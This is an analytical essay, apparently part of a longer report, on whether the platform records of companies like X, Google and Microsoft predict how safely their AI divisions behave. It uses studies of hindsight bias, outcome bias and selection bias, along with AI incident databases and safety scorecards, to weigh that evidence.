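X's record was a better guide to the timing of Grok 4's safety report than Musk's warnings were. But the warnings may be sincere. Fear of a catastrophe gives a developer a reason to test for dangerous capabilities, which Hendrycks said xAI had done, but much less reason to prevent offensive posts or help outside researchers. Musk has said he would "rather be a participant than a spectator" in AI's development, which explains how someone can fear a technology and still hurry to build it. Forecasters should therefore expect xAI to take more care over the risks Musk worries about than over others.

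### Tesla and SpaceX as a test

If X's record is attributed to Musk, the records of his other companies should be too, including their successes. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket has flown hundreds of missions with few failures and has carried NASA's astronauts since 2020. But a 2023 Reuters investigation documented at least 600 previously unreported injuries to SpaceX's workers, and in 2024 the US aviation regulator proposed fining the company for allegedly failing to follow the terms of its licences during two launches.

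Tesla's record is also mixed. Its cars have earned top ratings in US government crash tests. But in December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles in the United States after the road-safety regulator concluded that Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did too little to keep drivers attentive.

One possible reading of this record is that Musk's companies take most care when a failure would hurt the company itself or when a powerful customer, such as NASA, can refuse the product, and less when the harm falls on workers, bystanders or the public. Cook and Chan describe a lawsuit that would fit this reading if its claims are true. The civil-rights group NAACP and others allege that xAI runs dozens of gas turbines for a data centre in Mississippi without the necessary permit, putting its neighbours' health at risk. The US government has intervened on xAI's side.

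This reading predicts that Grok will be well engineered but offer weaker protection to people who never chose to use it, such as those whose photographs its users alter. But the reading rests on a handful of cases, and someone who already knew about Grok's scandals could easily have arrived at it by working backwards from them. It needs a test on conduct that is not yet known.

Musk's other companies also have their own managers. Gwynne Shotwell has been SpaceX's president since 2008, and she and her engineers may be as responsible as Musk for the reliability of its rockets. To be consistent, anyone who credits them with SpaceX's successes also has to consider whether the staff of X and xAI share the blame for those companies' failures.

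### Separating Musk from staff, money and market position

The table sets out what would distinguish Musk's influence from three other explanations for weak safeguards at xAI.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it | What is public so far |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's own preferences | Staff recommended a safeguard and he overruled them; practices changed soon after he stepped in or withdrew | Posts about X's checkmark and data access; edits to Grok's instructions that matched his views |
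| Staff and internal controls | Errors came from people he had not instructed; better reviewers reduced them while he stayed in charge | The accidental change of July 2025, which monitoring missed |
| Shortage of money or people | Safeguards improved when the budget grew, under the same managers | X's debts; little about the size or budget of xAI's safety team |
| Late entry to the market | Other new developers without Musk also released models early and published little | Established rivals also published some safety reports late |

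The last row matters because the same conduct may be weak or strong evidence about Musk, depending on how other new developers behave. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that xAI has an owner who resists outside scrutiny and that it is an ordinary late entrant. Suppose also that a developer with such an owner would release a model without a safety report 80% of the time, and an ordinary late entrant 50% of the time. Learning that xAI released Grok 4 without one raises the probability of the first explanation from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%. If ordinary late entrants omit the report only 20% of the time, the probability rises to 80%.

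Periods when Musk was busy elsewhere would provide another comparison. He spent much of early 2025 working for the US government. If internal records showed that xAI's staff approved releases more cautiously in those months than before or after, that would favour the person-level claim. If nothing changed, the staff had probably either absorbed his preferences or shared them from the start.

SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 offers a similar test of internal controls, because it changed the parent company but left Musk in control. If xAI now publishes fuller safety reports because SpaceX's lawyers or reviewers require them, controls can outweigh the owner's habits, and X's record under Musk will become a poorer guide to Grok. The record will become a better guide if SpaceX's reviewers object to a release and Musk overrules them.

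## Two errors in compiling a record: hindsight and counting only famous scandals

Anyone compiling a platform record already knows how some of the company's AI products turned out. That knowledge can make a failure look more foreseeable, and a decision look worse, than it was. It can also influence whether they blame the company, the division or the person in charge. A separate error arises in choosing which events to include, because people remember scandals and forget the launches that went well.

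### How knowing the result changes a judgement

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable after learning that it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 in experiments with students at two Israeli universities (reprinted in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff, 2003). One group read a short account of the 1814 war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, without its ending. Four other groups read the same account, each with a different ending, three of which were false. All the students then estimated how likely each of the four endings had been, given the facts in the account.

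In one version, students who had read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four stories. In every comparison, those who had read an ending rated it more likely than those who had read none, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. False endings had this effect too.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of British officers learning caution only after serious setbacks at 5.8 out of 7 on average, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they didn't know the ending, and they still overestimated what they would have known. Trying to ignore an AI failure while reading a company's history is therefore unlikely to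 prevent hindsight bias.

Replications of these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an open-science group's register of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful replication, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. Both failed replications also examined symptoms of depression and may come from the same project.

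The size of the effect in short, neutral stories is therefore uncertain. The evidence is stronger for harmful outcomes, which matter more for platform records. In *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, Kneer and Skoczen ran ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants. Compared with neutral outcomes, harmful ones led people to think harm had been more probable and whoever caused it had been more negligent.

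In the best-known legal experiment on hindsight, *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked 76 Stanford students whether a city should pay someone to watch a new drawbridge during the winter. The watchman would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood that would do $1 million of damage, so hiring him was worthwhile if the chance of a flood was above 10% a year. One group heard the evidence at a planning meeting before any flood, while the others heard the same evidence at a trial, after the city had decided against a watchman and the river had flooded a bakery.

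Only 24% of the students at the planning meeting (6 of 25) wanted to hire the watchman. At the trial, 57% (29 of 51) found that the city should have hired him, although they were told to judge the risk from what the city had known at the time. About half of the trial group also heard the judge warn about hindsight and ask them to imagine other ways events could have gone. The warning made almost no difference. Of those who heard it, 56% held the city liable, compared with 58% of those who did not.

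Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that a trial may invite people to assign blame in a way that a planning meeting does not. Their participants were also students who decided alone. But a 2016 study by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, found that professional judges show the bias too. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, had more success with an instruction given to jurors before the evidence. Applying that lesson to a company means estimating the risk of a launch before reading about its result, which is rarely possible with a famous case.

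### Judging a decision by its result

Hindsight bias changes how large a past risk seems, while *outcome bias* changes how people rate a decision even when they know how large the risk was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, separated the two by giving 20 students all the relevant information that the decision-maker had. In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and prolong his life but killed 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the decision 0.85 on average if the man survived and −0.05 if he died.

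The sample had only 20 students, and each rated both versions, so some remembered and repeated their earlier answers. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. They found a larger effect than the original study had, and it appeared even among participants who said the outcome should not count.

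Suppose 50 companies each release a chatbot after the same tests, and each release has a 2% chance of causing serious harm. On average, one company will have a scandal. People will call that company reckless and the other 49 careful, although all 50 took the same risk. A platform record that lists only harm will repeat this mistake. A better record would also include risky decisions that happened to turn out well, but outsiders seldom learn of those.

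Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision when observers don't know what the decision-maker knew. After a space-shuttle accident, for example, it is reasonable to suspect poor decisions until an inquiry finds otherwise. People judging Google or xAI from outside are usually in this position, so they can fairly treat a failure as a reason to investigate. If an investigation then shows what the company knew and tested, the outcome should have little further influence on how they rate the decision.

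### Choosing the unit after the failure

An observer who waits for an AI failure before choosing a unit of analysis can usually find a unit whose past matches the failure. At Google, for example, if Gemini kept a teenager talking all night, the observer could choose the whole company and cite the jury's verdict on YouTube's design. If a dangerous experiment went ahead without review, the observer could choose DeepMind and cite its inactive ethics board. If Google released a model too soon, the observer could blame Sergey Brin, who had urged DeepMind's staff to move faster.

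Each of these explanations might be correct. But a critic who would have chosen a different unit after a different failure has not shown that any of the three records predicts anything. Suppose each unit's record has a 30% chance of containing something that resembles the failure by coincidence. An observer who names one unit beforehand has a 30% chance of a spurious match. If the observer can choose among three independent units afterwards, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If the observer can also describe the failure in three ways, such as "careless with children", "slow to respond" or "hungry for growth", there are nine chances of a match, and the probability of at least one is 96%. Real records overlap, so the true figures would be lower, but they would still rise with the number of units and descriptions available.

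*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) describes the same problem in research. Its example is an imagined study of whether Democrats and Republicans perform differently on a mathematics test depending on whether the questions concern health care or the military. A difference found only among men would fit the theory, because men might be more ideological, but so would a difference found only among women, because women might be more sensitive to context. Even a researcher who honestly runs just one test is likely to find something, because different data would have suggested a different test.

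A critic who looked only at Musk therefore avoids hindsight only if they would also have looked at Musk had Grok failed in some other way, or not failed at all. Defenders can also choose the unit to suit the outcome. They can say that DeepMind is a separate laboratory after a scandal at YouTube, then credit Google after a scientific success at DeepMind.

Gelman and Loken say that they often form ideas after seeing the data, but they object to treating the data that suggested an idea as strong confirmation of it. The problem is worst when samples are small and measurements are noisy, as they are in most comparisons between a handful of technology companies.

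After a scandal, a person may be the most tempting unit to choose, because a long public life contains so many remarks and decisions. Fischhoff cites earlier research on how people rework the biographies of those they consider deviant until the present diagnosis seems inevitable. People can reinterpret a founder's old joke about breaking rules in the same way, though the founder may have told many other jokes that nobody now has a reason to look up.

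### Warnings written before the event

Internal documents can show that people at a company foresaw some failures. If an engineer wrote in March that a feature would harm children and it harmed them in June, hindsight can't have influenced the memo. Such documents are much better evidence than an observer's feeling that the company should have known.

But hindsight can still affect which memo people find and how clear it seems. Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the warnings before the attack on Pearl Harbor, wrote that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event. In *Judgment and Decision Making*, Fischhoff recalls how her book showed that hindsight had led people to blame the naval commander for missing signals that had been buried in noise. A large company also produces a lot of noise. Lawyers who search its files after an accident will look for the memo that predicted it, and have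 no reason to collect memos predicting accidents that never happened.

In the flood experiment, participants at both the meeting and the trial received such a warning, a memo from the city's disaster commission that listed flooding among the bridge's hazards and recommended considering a winter watchman. Three-quarters of those who read it before the flood still decided against hiring one. After a real flood, the same memo could have looked like proof that the city had ignored an obvious danger.

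A warning can still deserve action even if most warnings turn out to be false. Suppose a safety team sends managers 200 warnings a year, and the predicted harm follows in five cases, or 2.5%. If the harm would cost $100 million, the expected loss per warning is $2.5 million, so refusing a precaution that costs $1 million would be a mistake. Refusing one that costs $10 million could be reasonable, even if the harm later occurred. A forecaster therefore needs to know what precaution the safety team requested, what it would have cost and how often similar warnings were wrong.

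Public warnings are weaker evidence of foresight because they are often too general to show that a company foresaw a particular harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with the risk factors that companies report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). For 45% of the 1,901 incidents that could be matched to filings, a company involved had already disclosed that type of risk, but almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole.

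Internal warnings can also help identify the unit, because their senders and recipients show how far up a company the warnings went. The 2022 complaints from India about Microsoft's chatbot would be more useful to a forecaster if their readers were publicly known.

### Counting only the failures

*Selection on the outcome* means choosing cases because the thing to be explained happened in them. The political scientist Barbara Geddes uses research on economic growth to explain the problem in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990). Scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, whose economies had all grown quickly. All five governments had tightly controlled workers and unions, so many scholars concluded that controlling labour helped poor countries grow.

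Geddes scored a much larger group of developing countries on how severely they repressed labour, and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. The pattern disappeared, with repression explaining 7% of the variance in growth and the slope slightly negative. Slow-growing countries had repressed their workers just as often, but nobody had been studying them to explain rapid growth. Geddes adds that such a simple test can't prove the original idea false, since other factors might be hiding a real effect.

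Someone who collects AI scandals and then looks up each company's platform record makes the same mistake. Suppose researchers could examine 80 AI launches, 40 by units with poor platform records and 40 by units with good ones.

| Platform record of the unit | AI launches that failed | AI launches that did not fail | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 8 | 32 | 20% |
| Good | 8 | 32 | 20% |

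A critic could truthfully list eight cases in which a poor platform record came before an AI failure. A poor record doesn't help predict failure here, because units with good records failed just as often, but the eight detailed examples would still persuade many readers. The list would be the same if two or 16 of the 40 launches by units with good records had failed. With two failures, their failure rate would be 5%, and a poor record would be a valuable warning. With 16, the units with poor records would be the safer ones.

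Collecting all 16 failures would only partly fix the problem, because the critic would also need to count launches. Half of the failures came from units with poor platform records, but those units also made half of the launches. If they had made 80% of the launches, we should expect them to have about 80% of the failures even if their records made no difference.

The selection can also be indirect. When Geddes looked only at East Asian countries, repression seemed to explain 56% of the variance in growth. East Asia was growing unusually fast, so choosing countries by region had much the same effect as choosing them by growth rate. Choosing companies because they are often in the news could distort a study in a similar way, since scandals are one reason companies make the news.

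In *Insights and Pitfalls*, the political scientists Collier and Mahoney argue that even researchers who don't want to generalise beyond their own cases have reason to worry about selection bias. They also think critics of case studies sometimes misunderstand what a study is trying to explain. A detailed history of one failure can still show how it happened, for example that a manager overruled a tester, but not how often managers at that company overrule testers or whether they do so less at other companies.

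### Why larger units collect more scandals

If each product independently has a 5% chance of an incident in a given period, a unit with *n* products has a 1 − 0.95ⁿ chance of at least one.

| Products in the unit | Chance of at least one incident | Average number of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 0.15 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5 |
| 30 | 79% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 99% | 5 |

Suppose the unit with three products is an AI division and the unit with 100 is the company that owns it. The division's record is probably clean and the company's almost certainly contains an incident, so switching from one to the other changes the record even though nobody has behaved differently. A critic can therefore make almost any large technology group look bad by choosing the broadest unit, and a defender can often find a small division that has done nothing wrong yet.

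Time also raises the chance of a scandal, which matters when comparing founders. If running one company for one year carries a 5% chance of a scandal, someone who has run one company for three years has a 14% chance of at least one, and someone who has run four companies for ten years each has an 87% chance. Musk's record is long partly because he has run several large companies for many years, so a fair comparison would match him with people who have had similar careers or count scandals per company per year.

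Dividing by the number of products removes most of this effect, but small units remain hard to judge. A division with three products and no incidents has an observed rate of zero. Even if its true rate were 30% per product, it would have a 34% chance of having no incidents in the period. Its clean record is therefore weak evidence that it is careful.

Products also differ in how many people use them. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of incidents combines how much a product is used, how often each use causes harm and how likely someone is to report the harm. Suppose people use one chatbot 100 million times, it causes harm once per million uses, and a fifth of those harms become public. Its record will contain 20 incidents. If people use a rival 10 million times, it causes harm four times per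 million uses, and a tenth of those harms become public, its record will contain four. The rival causes harm four times as often per use but has a fifth as many recorded incidents.

Mengesha and colleagues also found that database entries can differ enormously in how much harm they represent. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news reports, for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but estimated that the 12 represented between about 10,000 and 110,000 instances of harm, because a few described whole groups of users rather than individuals. Conversely, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, warns that a single product can generate many entries, so a long list may describe one fault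 several times.

Researchers who compile such data also have to choose a unit. Allmendinger and colleagues counted an incident against a parent company if the parent, or a brand or subsidiary it owned at the time, had provided or deployed the system. Under this rule, Alphabet's record includes both Gemini and Google Search. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the incidents that the researchers could match to filings, partly because of how many products those companies have and how many people use them. The sample also leaves out companies that don't file with the SEC, such as OpenAI, which had more incidents than any filing company except Alphabet.

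Older counts could be ambiguous about the unit. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) lists the organisations that appeared most often as deployers in the AI Incident Database, with Tesla first at 39 incidents and Facebook second at 36. "Facebook" could mean the social network or the company now called Meta, whose count would include Instagram. The meaning of "deployer" can also vary. Allmendinger and colleagues mention an incident in which hackers exploited one of Meta's AI systems, and the database listed both the hackers and Meta as deployers.

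### Which incidents become public

Before an incident can enter a database, someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and its editors have to decide that it fits their definition of an incident. Mengesha and colleagues describe these steps as a series of filters whose biases multiply. If one kind of incident has an 80% chance of passing each of six filters and another has a 50% chance, about 26% of the first kind and fewer than 2% of the second will reach the database, roughly a 17-fold difference.

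According to Mengesha and colleagues, the incidents most likely to be recorded are sudden, dramatic and clearly caused by AI, with English-speaking victims who can make themselves heard. A shocking answer from an American chatbot is a typical example. Richards, Benn and Zilka similarly conclude in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) that news media prefer surprising or controversial events, that only a very small fraction of the reported incidents reach the AI Incident Database, and that almost all of those come from English-language reports. The number of articles attached to an incident is an unreliable measure of public attention, because one enthusiastic contributor may have submitted most of them.

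These biases can favour one division of a company over another. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* notes that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a product, rarely produce a reportable event. The plaintiff in the YouTube case had used the site for well over a decade before a jury considered its effects, whereas a chatbot that insults a user may be in the news the same day. If a video platform mostly causes slow harm and an AI division mostly causes sudden harm, the platform's recent record will look better than it should.

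A company that looks hard for problems may also appear worse than one that doesn't. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes an index of AI incidents for insurers, observes that the harms and banned accounts reported by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic partly reflect how much they spend on detection. In any case, companies seldom volunteer information about particular failures. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the matched incidents in their filings.

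Attention also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that growing public interest in AI leads people to report more incidents to the AI Incident Database, while familiarity makes each one less newsworthy. Mengesha and colleagues suggest comparing the same source across two periods, since a bias that stays constant will largely cancel out. But this doesn't work if coverage of the unit changes between the periods. Journalists probably paid more attention to Twitter's mistakes after Musk bought it, so a rise in reported incidents could come from worse conduct, closer scrutiny or both. The sale of the checkmark avoids this problem because it was a policy change anyone could see.

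*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* warns that the political leanings of the people who submit and review incidents could affect what a database contains. Musk, Zuckerberg and Google all have committed critics and admirers, so a forecaster should check whether contributors would have recorded similar conduct by a company they liked.

### The case for giving rare disasters more weight

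Someone could object that most launches are routine and reveal little about a company, whereas a disaster tests its managers and controls under pressure. A legislator who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe may also care much less about a developer's average conduct than about its worst. On this view, a few severe failures are the most informative part of a platform record, and uneventful launches mostly obscure them.

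*Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, supports part of this argument. It criticises courts for not systematically considering whether an outcome is evidence of the earlier risk or of the quality of a decision. A flood is some evidence that floods were likely, particularly if nobody had good data before. Severe failures are also harder to hide, so a comparison limited to them should be less affected by gaps in reporting.

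Severe failures are informative if careless companies have them much more often than careful ones. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a unit is careless. A careless unit's product has a 10% chance of a disaster, compared with 1% for a careful unit's product. If a unit with one product has a disaster, the probability that it is careless rises to 71%. A minor fault that affects 70% of careless units' products and 50% of careful units' would raise it only to 26%.

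But the same disaster is much weaker evidence of carelessness in a large company. With 100 products, a careful company has a 63% chance of at least one disaster, and a careless company is almost certain to have one. An observer who knows only that at least one disaster occurred should raise the probability of carelessness from 20% to just 28%. The uneventful launches are more informative. If the observer learns that the other 99 products had no disasters, the company is almost certainly careful, because a careless one would have had about ten.

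Hindsight bias also grows with the severity of the outcome, as Bigus and Georgiou note in reviewing research on negligence. How severe a failure becomes can depend on luck, such as whether a journalist or a child is the first to encounter it. A forecaster should therefore pay most attention to what an investigation reveals about the company's controls. In the Grok episode of July 2025, xAI's slowness to stop the posts matters more than how offensive they were. If someone had noticed the posts within ten minutes, the same mistaken code change might not appear in any record.

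## A comparison with the units fixed in advance

Organisations that publish scorecards on technology companies must choose their units of analysis before they start grading. Three well-known scorecards together cover Google, Microsoft and Musk's companies, but each uses different units, and none grades a controlling person.

### How three scorecards choose whom to grade

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI developers on 37 indicators. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, picked mainly the companies with the most capable models, based on a public leaderboard from April 2026. For Google, the index grades Google DeepMind, which received a C from the institute's expert panel. For Musk's companies, it grades xAI, which received an F. It doesn't grade Microsoft.

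The institute's indicator for safety incidents covers only AI products, so platform conduct should not affect the grades, but the reviewers did not always follow this rule. One of them marked Meta down for a $375 million jury finding about children's safety. The institute does not say which product the jury was considering. If it was Facebook or Instagram, Meta's platform record lowered its AI grade. Reviewers also linked Google DeepMind to lawsuits over Character.ai, another company's chatbot. They mentioned dissent among DeepMind employees over military contracts too, although Google signed the Pentagon deal.

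Ranking Digital Rights grades platforms on how openly they treat users' rights to privacy and free expression. It examines parent companies and individual services, and adds operating companies only for telecommunications groups (Ranking Digital Rights, 2019). It therefore judges Google, Microsoft and X at two levels. In the latest platform edition, Microsoft came first with 50% (Ranking Digital Rights, *2025 RDR Index spotlights stagnation from Big Tech despite seismic shifts*, 2025), Google second with 49% and X seventh with 40% (Ranking Digital Rights, *Google, LLC*, 2025). Google's score averages six services with equal weight, so YouTube counts as much as Google Drive. Gemini is not among the six, though Google's principles for developing AI affect the company's score.

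Ranking parent companies instead of their services can reverse the order. On freedom of expression, YouTube ranked above TikTok, but TikTok's owner, ByteDance, ranked above Google. Ranking Digital Rights' *Score changes since 2022* (2025) reports that the X service kept a commitment to respect human rights while its parent company made none.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), a Stanford-based project, scored 13 developers on how much they disclose. It graded each company on a single flagship model, such as Gemini 2.5 for Google and Grok 3 for xAI. A company's platforms matter in the index only if they supply training data or distribute the model to users. Microsoft took part in 2024 but declined in 2025. Wan and colleagues compiled reports for six companies that had not submitted one, but not for Microsoft.

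| Scorecard | Google | Microsoft | Musk's companies | Does platform conduct count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2026 | Google DeepMind: C | Not graded | xAI: F | Not by design, but reviewers may let it in |
| Ranking Digital Rights, 2025 | Google and six services: 49% | Microsoft and its services, including LinkedIn: 50% | X: 40% | Yes, it is the main subject |
| Wan and colleagues, 2025 | Google, for Gemini 2.5: in a middle group averaging 36 out of 100 | Declined to take part | xAI, for Grok 3: 14 out of 100 | Only as a source of data or an outlet for the model |

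Microsoft has the best platform score but no AI grade, so anyone who combines these scorecards to test whether companies with good platforms are also careful with AI will have to leave Microsoft out of the sample.

The lack of a grade for the people who control companies matters most for X. Ranking Digital Rights assessed Twitter just before Musk bought it, and by 2025 the score had fallen by 14.62 points, the largest drop the organisation has recorded. Ranking Digital Rights treats this as one company's decline, whereas a scorecard that graded the people in control would have separated the record before the sale from the record after it.

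### Six steps

A forecaster can avoid choosing the unit to fit the result by taking these steps in order:

1. State the AI conduct to be predicted, narrowly enough that two people would agree on whether it had happened.
2. Name the unit, and the links through which its past could affect the AI developer.
3. Fix a cut-off date and ignore any later evidence.
4. Collect every event that fits a written rule, successes included, and count how many opportunities the unit had.
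5. Compare the result with the base rate among similar firms.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with the other two units, and report all three answers.

A cut-off date will sometimes exclude something important. Ranking Digital Rights considered only policies in force on 1 August 2024, so it ignored a transparency report that X published that September and risk assessments by Google that the EU released in November. Making an exception for X might have made its score more accurate, but the researchers would then have had to decide which other companies deserved one, knowing whom each exception would help.

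The fourth step is safer if more than one person applies the rule. Wan and colleagues had two people independently score each company on each indicator. The two agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Ranking Digital Rights (2020) describes how its team compares the marks for each indicator across all the companies to check that similar conduct earned similar marks. If possible, people coding a platform record should also not know how the company's AI products turned out.

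### An example: will xAI publish its safety tests on time?

Suppose a forecaster had followed these steps for xAI at the end of 2024. The example can illustrate the method but not test it, because xAI's later conduct is now public.

The conduct to predict is whether xAI will test its next flagship model for risks before release and publish the results at release. The first unit is Musk, and the link is decision rights, because he controlled both X and xAI. The cut-off is 31 December 2024.

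The nearest equivalent on a platform is a transparency report, which includes figures on removed posts and government demands. The rule is to record whether X published one in each full calendar year of Musk's ownership. According to Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2025), X published none in 2023 and one in 2024. Musk's record is therefore one year out of two.

That gap looks less unusual when X is compared with other platforms. Half of the 14 companies that Ranking Digital Rights assessed published no figures on government demands for users' data. But large US technology companies tend to disclose more about such demands, so X compares worse with them than with the whole group. A forecaster should choose the comparison group before looking at the figures.

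Wan and colleagues found that only four of 13 AI developers (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) had tested for risks before release and published the results at release. A developer should not be part of its own base rate, so leaving out xAI gives four of 12, or 33%. Even if those 12 were a random sample of developers, the true rate could plausibly be from 14% to 61%. The figure also comes from 2025, after the cut-off, so a strict forecaster would need an earlier one. No earlier figure matches it exactly, because the 2025 edition merged several older questions about risk.

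To get from the base rate to a forecast, the forecaster has to assume how informative the platform record is. Suppose records like Musk's are twice as common among owners of developers that publish late or never as among owners of punctual ones. The odds that xAI will publish on time then fall from 1:2 to 1:4, a probability of 20%. The table shows the same calculation for the other two units. For the division, the assumption is that a record as good as the service's is 1.5 times as common among punctual developers as among late or non-publishing ones.

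| Unit | Platform record by the end of 2024 | Link to xAI at that date | Illustrative forecast that xAI publishes on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None, because the company that owned xAI did not own X | None needed, as there is no record to carry over | 33%, the base rate |
| Division: the service, including its years as Twitter | Reports in about 12 of 14 years, if Twitter published every year from 2011 to 2021 | Weak: X had eliminated its human rights team, and xAI had its own staff | 43% if the same staff handled both kinds of report, otherwise 33% |
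| Person: Musk | A report in one of two full years | Strong: he controlled both companies | 20% |

All three forecasts are below 50%, so the answer is "probably not" whichever unit the forecaster chooses. The choice changes only how confident the forecaster should be.

xAI did not meet the standard with Grok 3, and it later released Grok 4 without a report. This barely helps to identify the best unit, because a missed deadline was only 1.4 times as likely under a forecast of 20% (an 80% chance of a miss) as under a forecast of 43% (a 57% chance). Earlier releases of Grok would probably have been a better basis for a forecast than anything X had done.

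### The evidence for each case and unit

Researchers at Ranking Digital Rights score "no disclosure found" as zero but leave "not applicable" out of the average. A forecaster needs a similar distinction but shouldn't count missing evidence as bad conduct, because even careful companies rarely publish who approved a report.

The grid applies the same question about safety tests to all three cases in December 2026. "Missing" means the evidence probably exists but is not public. "Not comparable" means the unit has no suitable record.

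| | Company | Division | Controlling person or chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Publishing rules that cover both YouTube and Gemini. YouTube reports more about the content it restricts than Google's other services do, so any common rule seems loose. | YouTube's reports on removed videos, if the people who approve them also approve Gemini's. Missing: who approves each. | Decisions by Pichai to publish, delay or withhold reports in both businesses. Missing. |
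| Microsoft | Reports from LinkedIn, Xbox and Bing, and the timing of test results for Microsoft's own models. Microsoft has stopped updating its figures on advertising enforcement. | LinkedIn's or GitHub's reports, if the same staff publish model tests. Missing for Microsoft's own models. Not comparable for OpenAI's, which OpenAI tests. | Decisions by Nadella about reports in both businesses. Missing. |
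| Musk's companies | SpaceX's treatment of both kinds of report since February 2026. Not comparable: ten months is too short to judge a yearly report. | X's reports before and after its sale in 2022. Missing: whether the staff who prepare them also work on Grok's. | X's reports since Musk bought it. Missing: whether he decided to stop or delay any of them. |

The company column is the easiest to fill because companies publish reports under their own names, but that is no reason to think the company is the right unit. Company-wide evidence can hide differences between services. For example, Ranking Digital Rights (2022) found that Microsoft's policies protected users' rights better on Bing, Outlook and OneDrive than on LinkedIn and Skype.

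Almost all the evidence that would settle the question for individual people is missing. Musk announces decisions in public posts, which can make him seem the natural unit for X, but Pichai and Nadella may make just as many decisions in meetings that outsiders never hear about. A forecaster would need similar evidence about all three before concluding that Musk matters more to his companies than Pichai and Nadella do to theirs.

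### Are there enough cases to conclude anything?

One objection is that three companies, each with a few comparable releases, are too few to support any conclusion. Adding every company on the existing scorecards does not help much, because only four groups have both a platform score from Ranking Digital Rights and an AI grade from the Future of Life Institute. Google has the highest platform score, followed by Meta, Musk's companies and Alibaba. The order by AI grade is the same, except that Alibaba is ahead of Musk's xAI.

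That is weak support for arguing from platforms to AI. Four groups can be ranked in 24 ways, and four of those match the platform ranking at least this closely, so a random AI ranking would do as well 17% of the time. Amazon also doesn't fit the pattern, because its platforms tied for last place, far behind Meta's, yet Wan and colleagues scored it higher than Meta for openness about its AI. The inference also differs among the four groups. At Ranking Digital Rights' evidence cutoff in August 2024, Google's platforms and AI laboratory belonged to one company, while X and xAI had only an owner in common.

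A proper test would need many more developers. Suppose that 50% of developers with good platform records publish their safety tests on time, compared with 20% of those with poor records. Researchers would need about 39 developers in each group, or 78 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting even this large difference at the usual 5% significance level. Wan and colleagues scored 13, most of which have never run a large platform. Counting several releases from each developer would help less than the larger sample suggests, because the same managers often make the decisions for all of them.

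The objection is correct, but it applies at least as strongly to informal arguments, which rely on the same few companies without counting them. If detecting a large difference takes 78 developers, nobody can have learned from Google, Microsoft and Musk's companies that platform records in general predict AI conduct. A critic who is still certain about Grok because of X must have some other reason. Testimony that Musk overruled staff at both companies would be a good one, because it is direct evidence of a link and does not depend on a large sample. If the critic has only the resemblance between the two records, the argument is weak.

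Evidence that carries little weight may still be enough for a low-stakes decision. In the xAI example, the fall from 33% to 20% could justify asking xAI for its test results before the next release, but not banning the model.
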